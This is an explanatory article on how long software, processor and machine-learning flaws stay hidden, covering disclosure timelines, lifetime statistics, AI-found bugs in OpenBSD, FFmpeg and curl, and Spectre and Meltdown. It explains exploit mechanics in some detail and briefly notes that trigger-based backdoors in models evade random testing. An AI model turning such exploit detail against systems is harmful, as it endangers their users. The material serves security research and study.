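# How long flaws in machine learning systems stay hidden and how they are disclosed

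## What a hidden flaw is and how its age is measured

Some errors in computer systems go unnoticed for a long time. People have found ten- or twenty-year-old mistakes in widely used operating systems and in the design of processors. Over about thirty years, the security profession has developed customs for reporting such errors, and researchers have tried to measure how long they last.

A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program by hand, but a machine learning system's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the system does well on examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do with every input. A flaw can therefore stay hidden in a model that many people use daily, without being traceable to a line of code. To measure how long it stayed hidden, one has to decide what counts as a flaw and establish which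 dates in its history were recorded.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for sending reports of AI flaws to several organisations at once. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has already caused harm or loss or broken a policy. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose whenever a question mixes two units. The flaw exists from the day the chatbot can make this error, and an incident happens when a patient takes the dose.

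The same paper defines both hazard and vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. In practice, "vulnerability" implies an attacker, so it is best understood as a flaw that an attacker can use. The chatbot's dosing error is a hazard that involves no attacker.

A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each known vulnerability a number so that people can be sure they mean the same one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the year in that number is the year the number was reserved or the vulnerability was first published, so it doesn't show when the flaw began. The rules describe a vulnerability in almost the same words that Longpre and colleagues use for a flaw, except that the policy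 involved must be a security policy, so the dosing error would not qualify.

A machine learning system can have flaws in its learned weights. One of the older CVE records for machine learning, CVE-2019-20634, concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. An attacker who collected the filter's scores for many messages could train a copy of the model, then study the copy to learn which messages the original would let through. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, call this case less straightforward than an ordinary security hole because building the copy takes so many scored examples. Exposing the scores was a software mistake, but the attacker ultimately exploits scoring patterns that the filter learned from data and no programmer wrote.

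A flaw can also be in the training pipeline (the data, code, reward signals and infrastructure that produce a model). For example, a script might read a five-star rating scale upside down, so that training rewards the answers people disliked. Correcting the script does not fix the weights of models already trained with it.

Flaws can also come from the supply chain, meaning the outside libraries, datasets and pretrained models from which a developer assembles a system. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* discusses CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The flaw let an attacker run code on someone else's machine through a language model. A developer could introduce it into a system just by using the library, without writing faulty code or training a model.

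### The dates in a flaw's life

Six dates matter: when the flaw was introduced, when someone discovered it, when the maker received a report, when the maker released a fix, when a given user installed that fix, and when the details became public. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* uses a similar list that also includes when private and public exploitation began, and notes that the events can happen in different orders.

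In a hypothetical example, a flaw enters a program in March 2018. A researcher discovers it in March 2024 and reports it in April. The maker releases a fix in June, the details become public in July, and one user installs the fix in December.

| Interval | From | To | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden period | Introduction | First known discovery | 6 years |
| Time to fix | Report to the maker | Release of a fix | 2 months |
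| Lifetime | Introduction | Release of a fix | 6 years 3 months |
| Embargo | Report to the maker | Details public | 3 months |
| Patch gap | Release of a fix | Installation by the user | 6 months |

If that user had the program from the start, the exposure lasted six years and nine months, longer than any span in the table. Authors disagree about which of these spans to call the "lifetime", so two published lifetimes may not measure the same thing. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) ends the lifetime at the fix. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, ends it when an affected client installs the patch, but has to use the patch's release date instead, which makes its figures a lower bound.

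In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker about a flaw privately, and the details become public only after a set period, often 90 days. The embargo gives the maker time to prepare a fix, but a long one does not necessarily lower the risk, because malicious actors may find the same flaw independently, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

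*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a "zero notification paradigm" among researchers who study attacks on machine learning models, in which they publish their results without telling the developers first. For a flaw disclosed this way, the report date is the publication date, or there is no report at all. The time to fix then has to be measured from the day someone at the company read the paper, which is an imprecise starting point.

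How a flaw's timeline ends also depends on who runs the system. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes between a fix that is ready and one that is in place. Customers who install software themselves normally have to hear about a fix before they can apply it, but the maker of a hosted service can put the fix in place without telling the public. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers is a hosted service, so its patch gap can be close to zero, and an outsider may have no way to date the fix.

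The hidden period ends with the first *known* discovery, because someone may have found the flaw earlier and kept it private. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) objects on these grounds to recent announcements that an AI model has found a twenty-year-old bug. Government contractors, brokers and private laboratories have searched the same mature code for decades, so a bug's age proves only that nobody had patched it in public. There is some evidence of how long attackers can know about a flaw before it is disclosed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers used before disclosure. The attacks had run for 312 days on average, and one for 30 months.

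Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mainly examined which of these dates can be recovered from public, machine-readable records. For 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation, they found a disclosure date for 98%, a fix date for 15.7%, and the date of the report to the vendor for none. They could not recover the date of introduction either, because the records list affected versions but not when those versions appeared. The dates that do exist can be misleading. Of the 362 discovery dates, 192 fell after public disclosure because they recorded when a software distributor heard about the vulnerability. In another case, a publisher had added a 2026 vulnerability to a 2024 advisory, which made a 21-day gap between disclosure and fix come out as 744 days. The evidence is this incomplete even for ordinary software, which has had a vulnerability catalogue and a reporting culture for decades.

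### When a learned flaw begins

Even for hand-written code, the starting date is usually an estimate. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics* goes back through old versions of a program until the fault no longer reproduces, then uses the date of the last version in which it did. The paper acknowledges that this systematically understates the fault's true lifetime. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) covers bugs found by a Google service that tests open-source programs with generated inputs. The service narrows a bug's introduction down to a range of code changes, and the study counts from the late end of that range, which also makes flaws look younger than they are. The starting date also depends on whether one counts from the day a programmer committed the faulty line or, as Rescorla does, from the first release that contained it.

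The dates from which a flaw's age can be counted are often close together in code but can be years apart in a learned system. Suppose a company collects photographs in 2019, some with wrong labels, trains a model on them in 2021 and releases a product in 2022. In 2025 a researcher finds that the product fails on the kind of picture that was mislabelled. The flaw stayed hidden for six years counting from the data, four from the training and three from the release. All three counts are valid, because someone who inspected the data could have caught the problem in 2019, someone who tested the model could have caught it in 2021, and users were exposed only from 2022. If a second company adapted the model for its own product in 2024, that product would be one year old in 2025, but its flaw would be six years old counting from the data. A figure for how long a learned flaw stayed hidden therefore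 means little without the date the count starts from.

A system can become flawed without changing. The CVE Program allows its numbering authorities to recognise a new vulnerability when growing computing power makes an old cryptographic algorithm insecure, or when attitudes to unencrypted protocols change. Machine learning systems seem especially prone to this, because whether a chatbot's answer counts as a flaw depends on a policy. If a company tightens its policy, a previously acceptable answer can become a flaw even though the model's weights haven't changed.

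### How fast hidden flaws come to light

The simplest model assumes that every flaw still hidden has the same chance of discovery in each unit of time, however old it is. Call the mean hidden period m. In a short stretch of time d, a flaw then escapes discovery with probability of about 1 − d/m. Multiply that across all the short stretches up to time t and the chance of having escaped throughout approaches e^(−t/m). The share found by time t is the rest:

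share found = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If flaws stay hidden for five years on average, the model predicts that people will find 18% of them in the first year, 63% within five years and 86% within ten. About 2% will still be hidden after twenty. In this model, a hidden flaw's chance of being found doesn't change with its age, so a flaw that has already been hidden for ten years will stay hidden for another five on average.

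Rescorla applies the same idea to a whole product with N flaws. The expected number of finds per unit of time is proportional to the number of flaws remaining, which gives a rate of Nbe^(−bt), where b is the constant 1/m. Adding up the finds to time t and dividing by N gives the formula above. Rescorla wanted to know whether finding flaws uses up the supply. The data could not rule out that the number of finds per month in a given piece of software stays level for long periods, as it would if the supply were practically endless.

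The exponential model fits only some of the evidence. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, times to detection follow an exponential curve. But *SyzRetrospector*, by Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, reports that delays follow power laws for bugs that Google's automated tester Syzbot found in the Linux kernel. Under power laws, very long waits are much more common than the exponential model allows. The paper also shows why the model's assumption of a constant discovery rate can fail. Of the bugs Syzbot found, 68% had spent part of their lives in a state in which Syzbot could not have found them. One memory leak entered the kernel in August 2014, but Syzbot had no chance of finding it until 20 September 2020, when it received a description of the file system concerned. It found the leak 57 days later.

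Some flaws are harder to find than others, so the overall rate of discovery falls over time even if each flaw has a constant rate of its own. Suppose half the flaws have a mean hidden period of one year and the other half twenty years. After five years, people have found 61% of the total. Nearly all the remaining flaws are difficult ones with an expected wait of about twenty more years, so extrapolating from the early finds would greatly underestimate how long they will stay hidden.

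A related formula concerns testing. If a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, a single check misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that appears once in a thousand uses, a hundred checks give a 10% chance of seeing it, a thousand give 63%, and about three thousand give 95%. The two formulas are nearly equivalent when p is small, because (1 − p)^n is then close to e^(−pn), so r checks per year correspond to a mean hidden period of 1/(pr) years. A fault that appears once in a million uses would on average stay hidden for a hundred years in a test programme that makes ten thousand checks a year. In a product that answers a million questions a day, a user would encounter it on the first day or so, but might not recognise it as a fault or report it.

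The checks must be independent, because ten thousand near-copies of one question reveal little more than a single check. For a backdoor, a behaviour planted on purpose that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, p can be so small that random testing is very unlikely to find it. If the trigger is one particular string of eight letters, there are about 209 billion candidates, and a billion random guesses have roughly a 0.5% chance of hitting it.

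### The flaws missing from the data

A flaw's hidden period can be measured only after somebody finds the flaw. If three flaws enter a system on the same day and stay hidden for 1, 5 and 20 years, their average hidden period is 8.7 years. A researcher who watches for six years sees only the first two and reports an average of three years. This bias is called truncation. The researcher cannot tell from the data that the longest-lived flaw is missing.

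The underestimate grows when new flaws keep arriving. Suppose one flaw of each kind enters at the start of each of the six years. By the end, the researcher has seen all six one-year flaws, two of the five-year flaws and none of the twenty-year flaws. The average age of the flaws found is now two years, less than a quarter of the true average. If the researcher keeps watching, the average will rise year after year, even though neither the flaws nor the people looking for them have changed.

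Censoring is a milder problem than truncation, and there are ways to handle it. A fault's lifetime is censored when the fault is observed but its beginning or end falls outside the study period. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) puts an upper bound on such lifespans by assuming that faults already present in version 2.6.0 dated back to Linux 1.0. With truncation, there is no observed fault to reason about in this way. Rescorla acknowledges that the method cannot detect a vulnerability that outlasts the study period, and that the size of the resulting error cannot be measured.

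Researchers' choice of what to study can add to the problem. *SyzRetrospector* leaves out most bugs that took more than 30 minutes to reproduce, because tracing each one back could have taken days. Many of these bugs depend on a rare coincidence of timing, which makes them hard to find, and the paper acknowledges that the true average delay is probably higher than the one it reports.

The observation period for learned systems is still short. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so as of December 2026 no flaw in it can have been recorded as hidden for much more than four years after release, even if some of its flaws would take twenty years to find.

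## How long flaws survive in Linux and OpenBSD

Open-source software is good for measuring how long flaws last because its developers keep a public history of every change. Each change, or commit, is stored with its date, its author and the lines added or removed. Researchers can usually find the commit that fixed a vulnerability, but finding the one that introduced it is much harder. Published figures differ partly because researchers estimate the date of introduction in different ways.

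### Dating a vulnerability from its fix

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 CVE records from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and the encryption library OpenSSL. They linked each record to the commits that fixed it, then worked backwards with git blame, which shows the commit that last changed a given line. If a fix only added lines, such as a missing check, they looked at the lines next to the new ones.

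A fix that touches ten lines may lead back to several earlier commits, and any of them could have introduced the vulnerability. An earlier study by Li and Paxson took the most recent one, which gives a lower bound on the lifetime. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested that rule on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced by hand, and it made the average lifetime 347 days too short. They used a weighted average of the dates instead:

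estimated date = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of commit i, and bᵢ is the number of times the tool pointed to it. If the tool points eight times to a commit from January 2012 and twice to one from January 2017, the estimate is January 2013.

On the same 1,171 cases, this rule overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. The errors for individual vulnerabilities have a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the method can't date any particular one. It works for averages because the errors roughly cancel out. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for the average is about 395 days with 20 vulnerabilities and about 176 days with 100.

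### Four years on average

The method gave lifetimes for 5,436 of the vulnerabilities. The mean was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years, and the median was just under three years. Project means ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium to 8.7 years in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic. The Linux kernel's mean was 4.7 years.

The lifetimes fit the exponential curve that a constant discovery rate would produce. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data, and it fits better than the power law that *SyzRetrospector* reported for the delays of one automated tester. Beyond 5,000 days there are fewer vulnerabilities than the curve predicts, as expected when much of the code is younger than that.

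An exponential curve suggests that the vulnerabilities in a project are about equally hard to find, as Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded. Another of their results agrees with this. Some types of vulnerability seemed to last longer than others across all the projects together, but only because the projects contain different mixes of types. Within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone, the differences were no longer statistically significant. However, the curve describes only vulnerabilities that somebody has found and fixed, so a group that is much harder to find could exist without affecting it.

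The mean lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that new vulnerabilities arrive at least as fast as developers fix existing ones than that developers now introduce fewer. If developers were introducing fewer, the ones left to fix would be increasingly old, but the shape of the distribution of lifetimes should also have changed. It stayed exponential while its mean grew. Some of the rise must also come from the ageing of the code, since a vulnerability can't be older than the program it is in. In the four projects where they compared the two, average code age and average vulnerability lifetime moved together.

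### 125,183 bug fixes in the Linux kernel

When Linux developers fix a bug, they can add a line to the commit message beginning "Fixes:" that names the commit that introduced it, which often makes this kind of estimation unnecessary. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, searched the kernel's history for these lines and found 125,183 bugs, with a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years.

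The longest lifetime was 20.7 years, for a buffer overflow in ethtool, the part of the kernel that handles network card settings. The data could not have shown a longer one, because the history begins in April 2005 and Qu searched it in January 2026, so the bug may well be older. Alexopoulos and colleagues left such cases out of their hand-traced set for this reason.

A memory leak in the kernel's network filter lasted 19 years, from August 2006 to August 2025. A developer had introduced it while fixing a bug that made the system freeze. The person who fixed the leak had to run a particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

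Qu had started with a smaller sample that contained only fixes from 2025, and its bugs were noticeably older:

| Sample | Bugs | Mean (years) | Median (years) | Lasted five years or more | Lasted ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes from 2025 | 9,876 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 19.4% | 6.6% |
| Full history, 2005–2025 | 125,183 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 13.5% | 4.2% |

Qu considers the first sample biased because the fixes made in 2025 included a backlog of very old bugs. But the full history is biased in the other direction. A bug fixed in 2010 can have a recorded lifetime of five years at most, so the early years contribute almost no long lifetimes. In the earlier example, the three kinds of flaw stay hidden for 1, 5 and 20 years. If one of each enters the code every year, people find one of each in the twenty-first year, and the average of 8.7 years is correct. Pooling all the finds from those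 21 years gives an average of only 3.7 years, because they include 21 of the one-year flaws and just two of the twenty-year ones. The 2025 sample may therefore be less misleading than the full history.

Truncation also distorts Qu's most encouraging result, that developers seem to be fixing bugs sooner. Among bugs fixed by January 2026, 54% of those introduced in 2018 were fixed within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. Qu calls this a fairer comparison than average lifetimes, since a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. But it still leaves out bugs that had not been fixed by January 2026. About 7,650 of the 11,090 fixed bugs from 2022 were fixed within a year. If another 4,000 bugs from that year are still hidden, the true share is 51%. The 2018 figure is also too high, but probably by less, because people have had four more years to find the bugs that stay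 hidden longest.

The same series starts at 0% for 2010, which is hard to believe, because developers must have fixed some of that year's bugs within months. Few of them probably wrote the "Fixes:" line at the time, so only the slow fixes left a record. Even in the full history, only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix have the line.

Most of these bugs are not vulnerabilities. Only 158 of the 125,183 records carry a CVE number. That is surely an undercount, but Alexopoulos and colleagues tried several methods and could match only 1,473 Linux vulnerabilities to fixes. The difference between bugs and vulnerabilities probably helps explain why their mean lifetime for Linux is more than twice Qu's. They point out that many bugs never get a CVE number because developers fix them before the next release, so vulnerability data lack many of the shortest lifetimes.

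The two studies also differ on whether some kinds of bug stay hidden longer than others. In Qu's data, race conditions (errors that depend on the exact timing of parallel operations) lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for attempts to use an empty pointer. Qu's sample is much larger than the earlier one, but Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in the commit messages and could not sort many of them.

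### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers put security first. Shi, Zou and colleagues report in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that its entire code base has been through a large manual audit. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The flaw was found by Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from their employer, Anthropic.

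The flaw was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses for reliable delivery. The sender numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. In 1998 OpenBSD added SACK, an extension that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges. Acknowledging bytes 1–10 and 15–20, for example, shows the sender that 11–14 are missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of these holes. For each newly acknowledged range, it shrinks or deletes the holes that the range covers, and adds a hole to the end of the list if the range reveals a new gap.

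The code contained two mistakes. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. And if a single range deleted the only hole in the list and also required a new one, the kernel tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, which crashed the machine. This second situation looks impossible, because the range would have to start at or below the start of the hole to delete it, but above the highest byte acknowledged so far to create a new one.

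An attacker could satisfy both conditions because of the way OpenBSD compared the numbers. TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after about 4.3 billion. To find which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked the sign of the result. This works if the two numbers are less than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) apart, as real ones always are.

Suppose the hole starts at byte 1,000, the highest acknowledged byte is 1,500, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 2³¹ + 1,200. Subtracting 1,000 gives 2³¹ + 200, which is too large for a signed 32-bit number, so it turns negative and the range seems to start below the hole. Subtracting 1,500 gives 2³¹ − 300, which fits, so the range also seems to start above the highest byte. The kernel deletes the hole, tries to add another and crashes. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responded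 over TCP this way.

People and tools probably missed the flaw for so long because its trigger is so unlikely. The missing check on the start of the range is harmless in normal use, and someone reading the code would naturally conclude that no number can be both below the hole and above the highest byte. A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, would first have to open a connection and get it into a state with exactly one hole. Even then, in the example, at most about 500 of the 4.3 billion possible starting values meet both conditions, or roughly one in nine million.

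Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, telling it to concentrate on a different file each time. The whole search cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen less serious findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but that figure understates the cost of the discovery because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

In March 2026, OpenBSD fixed a flaw in which TCP packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel (OpenBSD, 2026). According to a German news report, heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the fix took three lines of code and the project classed it as a reliability fix. Anyone who compiles flaw lifetimes from security notices alone would miss it.

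A vulnerability lifetime of 27 years is compatible with a mean lifetime of four years. In the exponential model, about one vulnerability in 700 would last that long, and Anthropic chose its published examples from the thousands it found.

### A flaw with two birthdays, and a disappointing search

The same model found an old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many services use. H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices, usually only a handful. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Each entry has 16 bits, and FFmpeg uses the largest possible value, 65,535, to mean that the block belongs to no slice. But the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position outside the picture as part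 of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't.

This flaw has two possible starting dates. The confusion over 65,535 goes back to the 2003 commit that introduced the H.264 decoder, but attackers could not use it until a programmer reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues count from 2010 and call it a 16-year-old vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first commit that contributed to a flaw, which would make this one 23 years old.

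FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, but a fuzzer that randomly changes ordinary videos is unlikely ever to produce a frame with 65,536 slices. The model found this and several other vulnerabilities in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000 in total. The slice flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes to the wrong place in memory and crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do anything worse with it.

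The model found much less in curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Curl's lead developer describes the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). In May 2026 Stenberg received a report from someone who had run the model on curl's 176,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

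Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing. But other AI tools had already searched the same code, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVE records in the previous eight to ten months. As Stenberg says, those earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about how good the model is in general, but it does show that a new tool may find little in code that similar tools have just searched.

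### Old flaws in the records of 2026

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are individual cases that the model's maker chose to publish. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider change in public vulnerability records by counting vulnerabilities that were at least ten years old and rated Critical or High. From July to October 2026, people reported these at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

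Most of the increase came from a general surge in vulnerability records. The share of old, severe vulnerabilities among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so the figure does not mean that finders have turned mainly to old code. Few records name the tool behind a discovery, so it's unclear how much of the change is due to AI.

The biggest limitation is that Lbath and colleagues could determine the age of the code for most kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others. If the software with traceable release dates differs from the rest, for example because its maintainers are more careful, the result may not apply to software in general.

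### Does finding flaws use them up?

Fixing a flaw noticeably reduces an attacker's chance of finding another if the program has only a few, but hardly changes it if the supply is practically endless. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about which is true of real software. Rescorla's 2005 paper found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws. A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* examined OpenBSD's vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2005 and concluded that the system was becoming more secure with age.

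Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, with 263 vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release. This density fell in inherited code but fluctuated without a clear trend in new code. They concluded that OpenBSD had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. On this account, the improvement comes from fixing existing code.

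Truncation can produce a similar decline, however. People had 21 years to find the vulnerabilities in a 1999 release before the study ended, but only one year for a 2019 release. If vulnerabilities stayed hidden for four years on average, people would have found more than 99% of those in the older release by 2020 and 22% of those in the newer one. The older release would then appear to have more than four times the vulnerability density of the newer one, even if their true densities were the same. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the real density of the last few releases may be higher than their figures. Their counts also omit the SACK flaw, which was in the code for almost the whole period they studied, because nobody reported it until 2026.

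Under the same assumption, people would have found about 98% of the vulnerabilities in a 2005 release by 2020, so the earlier part of the decline is probably mostly real. Even a real decline doesn't prove depletion. The density of a growing program can fall because it gains lines faster than vulnerabilities. Discoveries can also become rarer because fewer people are looking, as Alexopoulos and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work.

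The data from Alexopoulos and colleagues offer some support for both sides. They found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. But vulnerabilities were on average younger than the code around them, and in some projects, including Chromium, the gap was widening. One would expect this if the oldest parts of a program were gradually running out of flaws. It could also happen if nobody was searching those parts, but the researchers doubted that people search old code much less than slightly newer code.

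Another possibility, suggested by the flaws found in 2026, is that people were looking but their methods could not find what was left. The history of fuzzing in Linux also suggests this. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzers, which came into wide use around 2016, to reveal many very old memory errors at first and then shorten the average lifetime, but they saw neither effect in Linux. In the kernel's USB code, one researcher reported batches of vulnerabilities in 2017 and 2019, and a different team then used a new technique to find more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

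A search probably uses up the flaws its method can find but leaves others that a different method could find. That would explain why one model found little in curl, which similar tools had just searched, but found a serious flaw in OpenBSD after decades of human review. It would also explain why Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that old flaws are running out in the code they could date.

Curl may become a useful test of whether a project's flaws are running out. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl up 2026 summary* that by about March 2026 a flood of poor AI-written reports had given way to a flood of good ones. More suspected flaws arrived while Stenberg was writing about the single find, and he hopes to repeat the AI scans until they stop finding anything new. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he reports that the project joined a service in late October in which Anthropic scans open-source code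 at intervals. If the number of finds falls while scanning continues at the same rate, that will be better evidence of depletion than a count of the flaws people happened to report.

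## Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws found after two decades

In January 2018, researchers announced two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that let a program read passwords and other data it should not have been able to access. The flaws came from techniques for making processors faster, which Intel had used since the 1990s. Changing a few lines of code removed the old flaw in OpenBSD, but nobody can change the circuits of a processor that is already in someone's computer.

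### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor can need several hundred clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory, long enough to carry out many other instructions, so it works ahead instead of waiting. In out-of-order execution, it starts later instructions before earlier ones have finished. Speculative execution applies to branches, the points where a program can take more than one path. If the value that determines the path hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the path from past behaviour and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and returns to the branch. The program's output is the same as if the processor had waited.

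However, any data the processor fetched while working ahead stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time a read to find out whether the data was in the cache. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, because the information comes from a physical effect of the computation and not from its output.

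An attacker can use the cache to read a secret one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker prepares 256 blocks of memory, makes sure none is in the cache, and gets the processor to run two instructions ahead of time. The first reads the secret byte, and the second reads the block with that number. If the byte is 84, block 84 ends up in the cache. The processor then discards the results of both instructions, so the program never receives the byte directly. But when the attacker times a read from each block, block 84 is the fastest because it is in the cache. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the effect with this value.

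### Two ways to reach the secret

Meltdown and Spectre both read secrets through the cache, but they get the processor to touch the secret in different ways.

In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's program tries to read the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but on a vulnerable chip the next few instructions can use the value before the block takes effect. At the time, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space, marked as off limits. It usually included all or most of the computer's physical memory, so an attacker could read nearly everything. Lipp and colleagues read up to 503 kilobytes per second with about 0.02% of the bytes wrong, and recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

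A Spectre attack makes another program leak its own data. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that checks whether a number is within the length of a list before using it to look up an item. The attacker first sends many acceptable numbers, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker sends a number far beyond the end of the list. While the processor waits for the list's length to arrive from memory, it predicts success, reads a secret beyond the end of the list and uses that secret to choose what to fetch next. The program's code is correct, and it would never make this read if the processor ran the instructions in order. Kocher and colleagues also carried out the attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and read data from the browser running it.

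Another form of Spectre manipulates the processor's predictions of where a program will jump next, so that the processor briefly runs a fragment of the victim's code that the attacker has picked. Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, used this form from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out. The attack read the host kernel's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second (Horn, 2018).

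Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some Arm designs but apparently none from AMD, according to Communications of the ACM. Spectre affected processors from all three.

### Twenty-two years, or seven

The security company Flashpoint quotes a statement from Google that Meltdown potentially affected "effectively every processor since 1995" from Intel, with a few exceptions. Counting from 1995, the flaw had been hidden for 22 years when Horn found it in 2017. But that range was inferred from the processors' design, and the tests behind it had succeeded only on processors released from 2011 onwards. Lipp and colleagues date the first affected Intel designs to 2010 or earlier, so seven years is the safest minimum. The standard method for out-of-order execution, the idea underlying the flaw, dates from 1967.

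Hackaday (2018) reports that a paper from the early 1990s warned of the danger of fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. By the time of Meltdown, researchers had known for more than twenty years that hardware optimisations could undermine secure software. According to Lipp and colleagues, industry and academia accepted this in exchange for speed and expected developers of cryptographic software to protect their own code. In a manual that Horn quotes, Intel had also disclosed that the processor can load data before it determines which way a branch will go.

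### Seven months of secrecy

Horn discovered the flaws in April 2017 and reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June. Intel told Microsoft soon afterwards, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The details became public on 3 January 2018, after a 216-day embargo. Project Zero normally allows 90 days, but *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists Spectre and Meltdown among the rare exceptions.

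Chip makers, operating system developers, computer makers and cloud companies all had to work on the repairs. Schneier points out in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that involving so many companies makes a secret much harder to keep. Secrecy was particularly difficult for Linux because its developers work in public. They began adding KAISER, a large change that separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs, without fully explaining the urgency. One observer remarked that it looked like a security patch with a deadline. The news came out about a week before the planned date. In *14th January 2018*, Willison (2018) considers the public Linux patches the biggest clue.

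The companies also kept the flaws secret from people who could have helped. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained about how the companies had handled the flaws, All About Circuits reports. Intel did not warn the US government before publication. It later told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, according to Digital Trends.

### Why several teams found the flaws at once

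Ten other people had reported the flaws before publication, including a group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher, researchers at Graz University of Technology and employees of Cyberus Technology. For two decades nobody had publicly shown such an attack, and then several teams developed one within months of each other.

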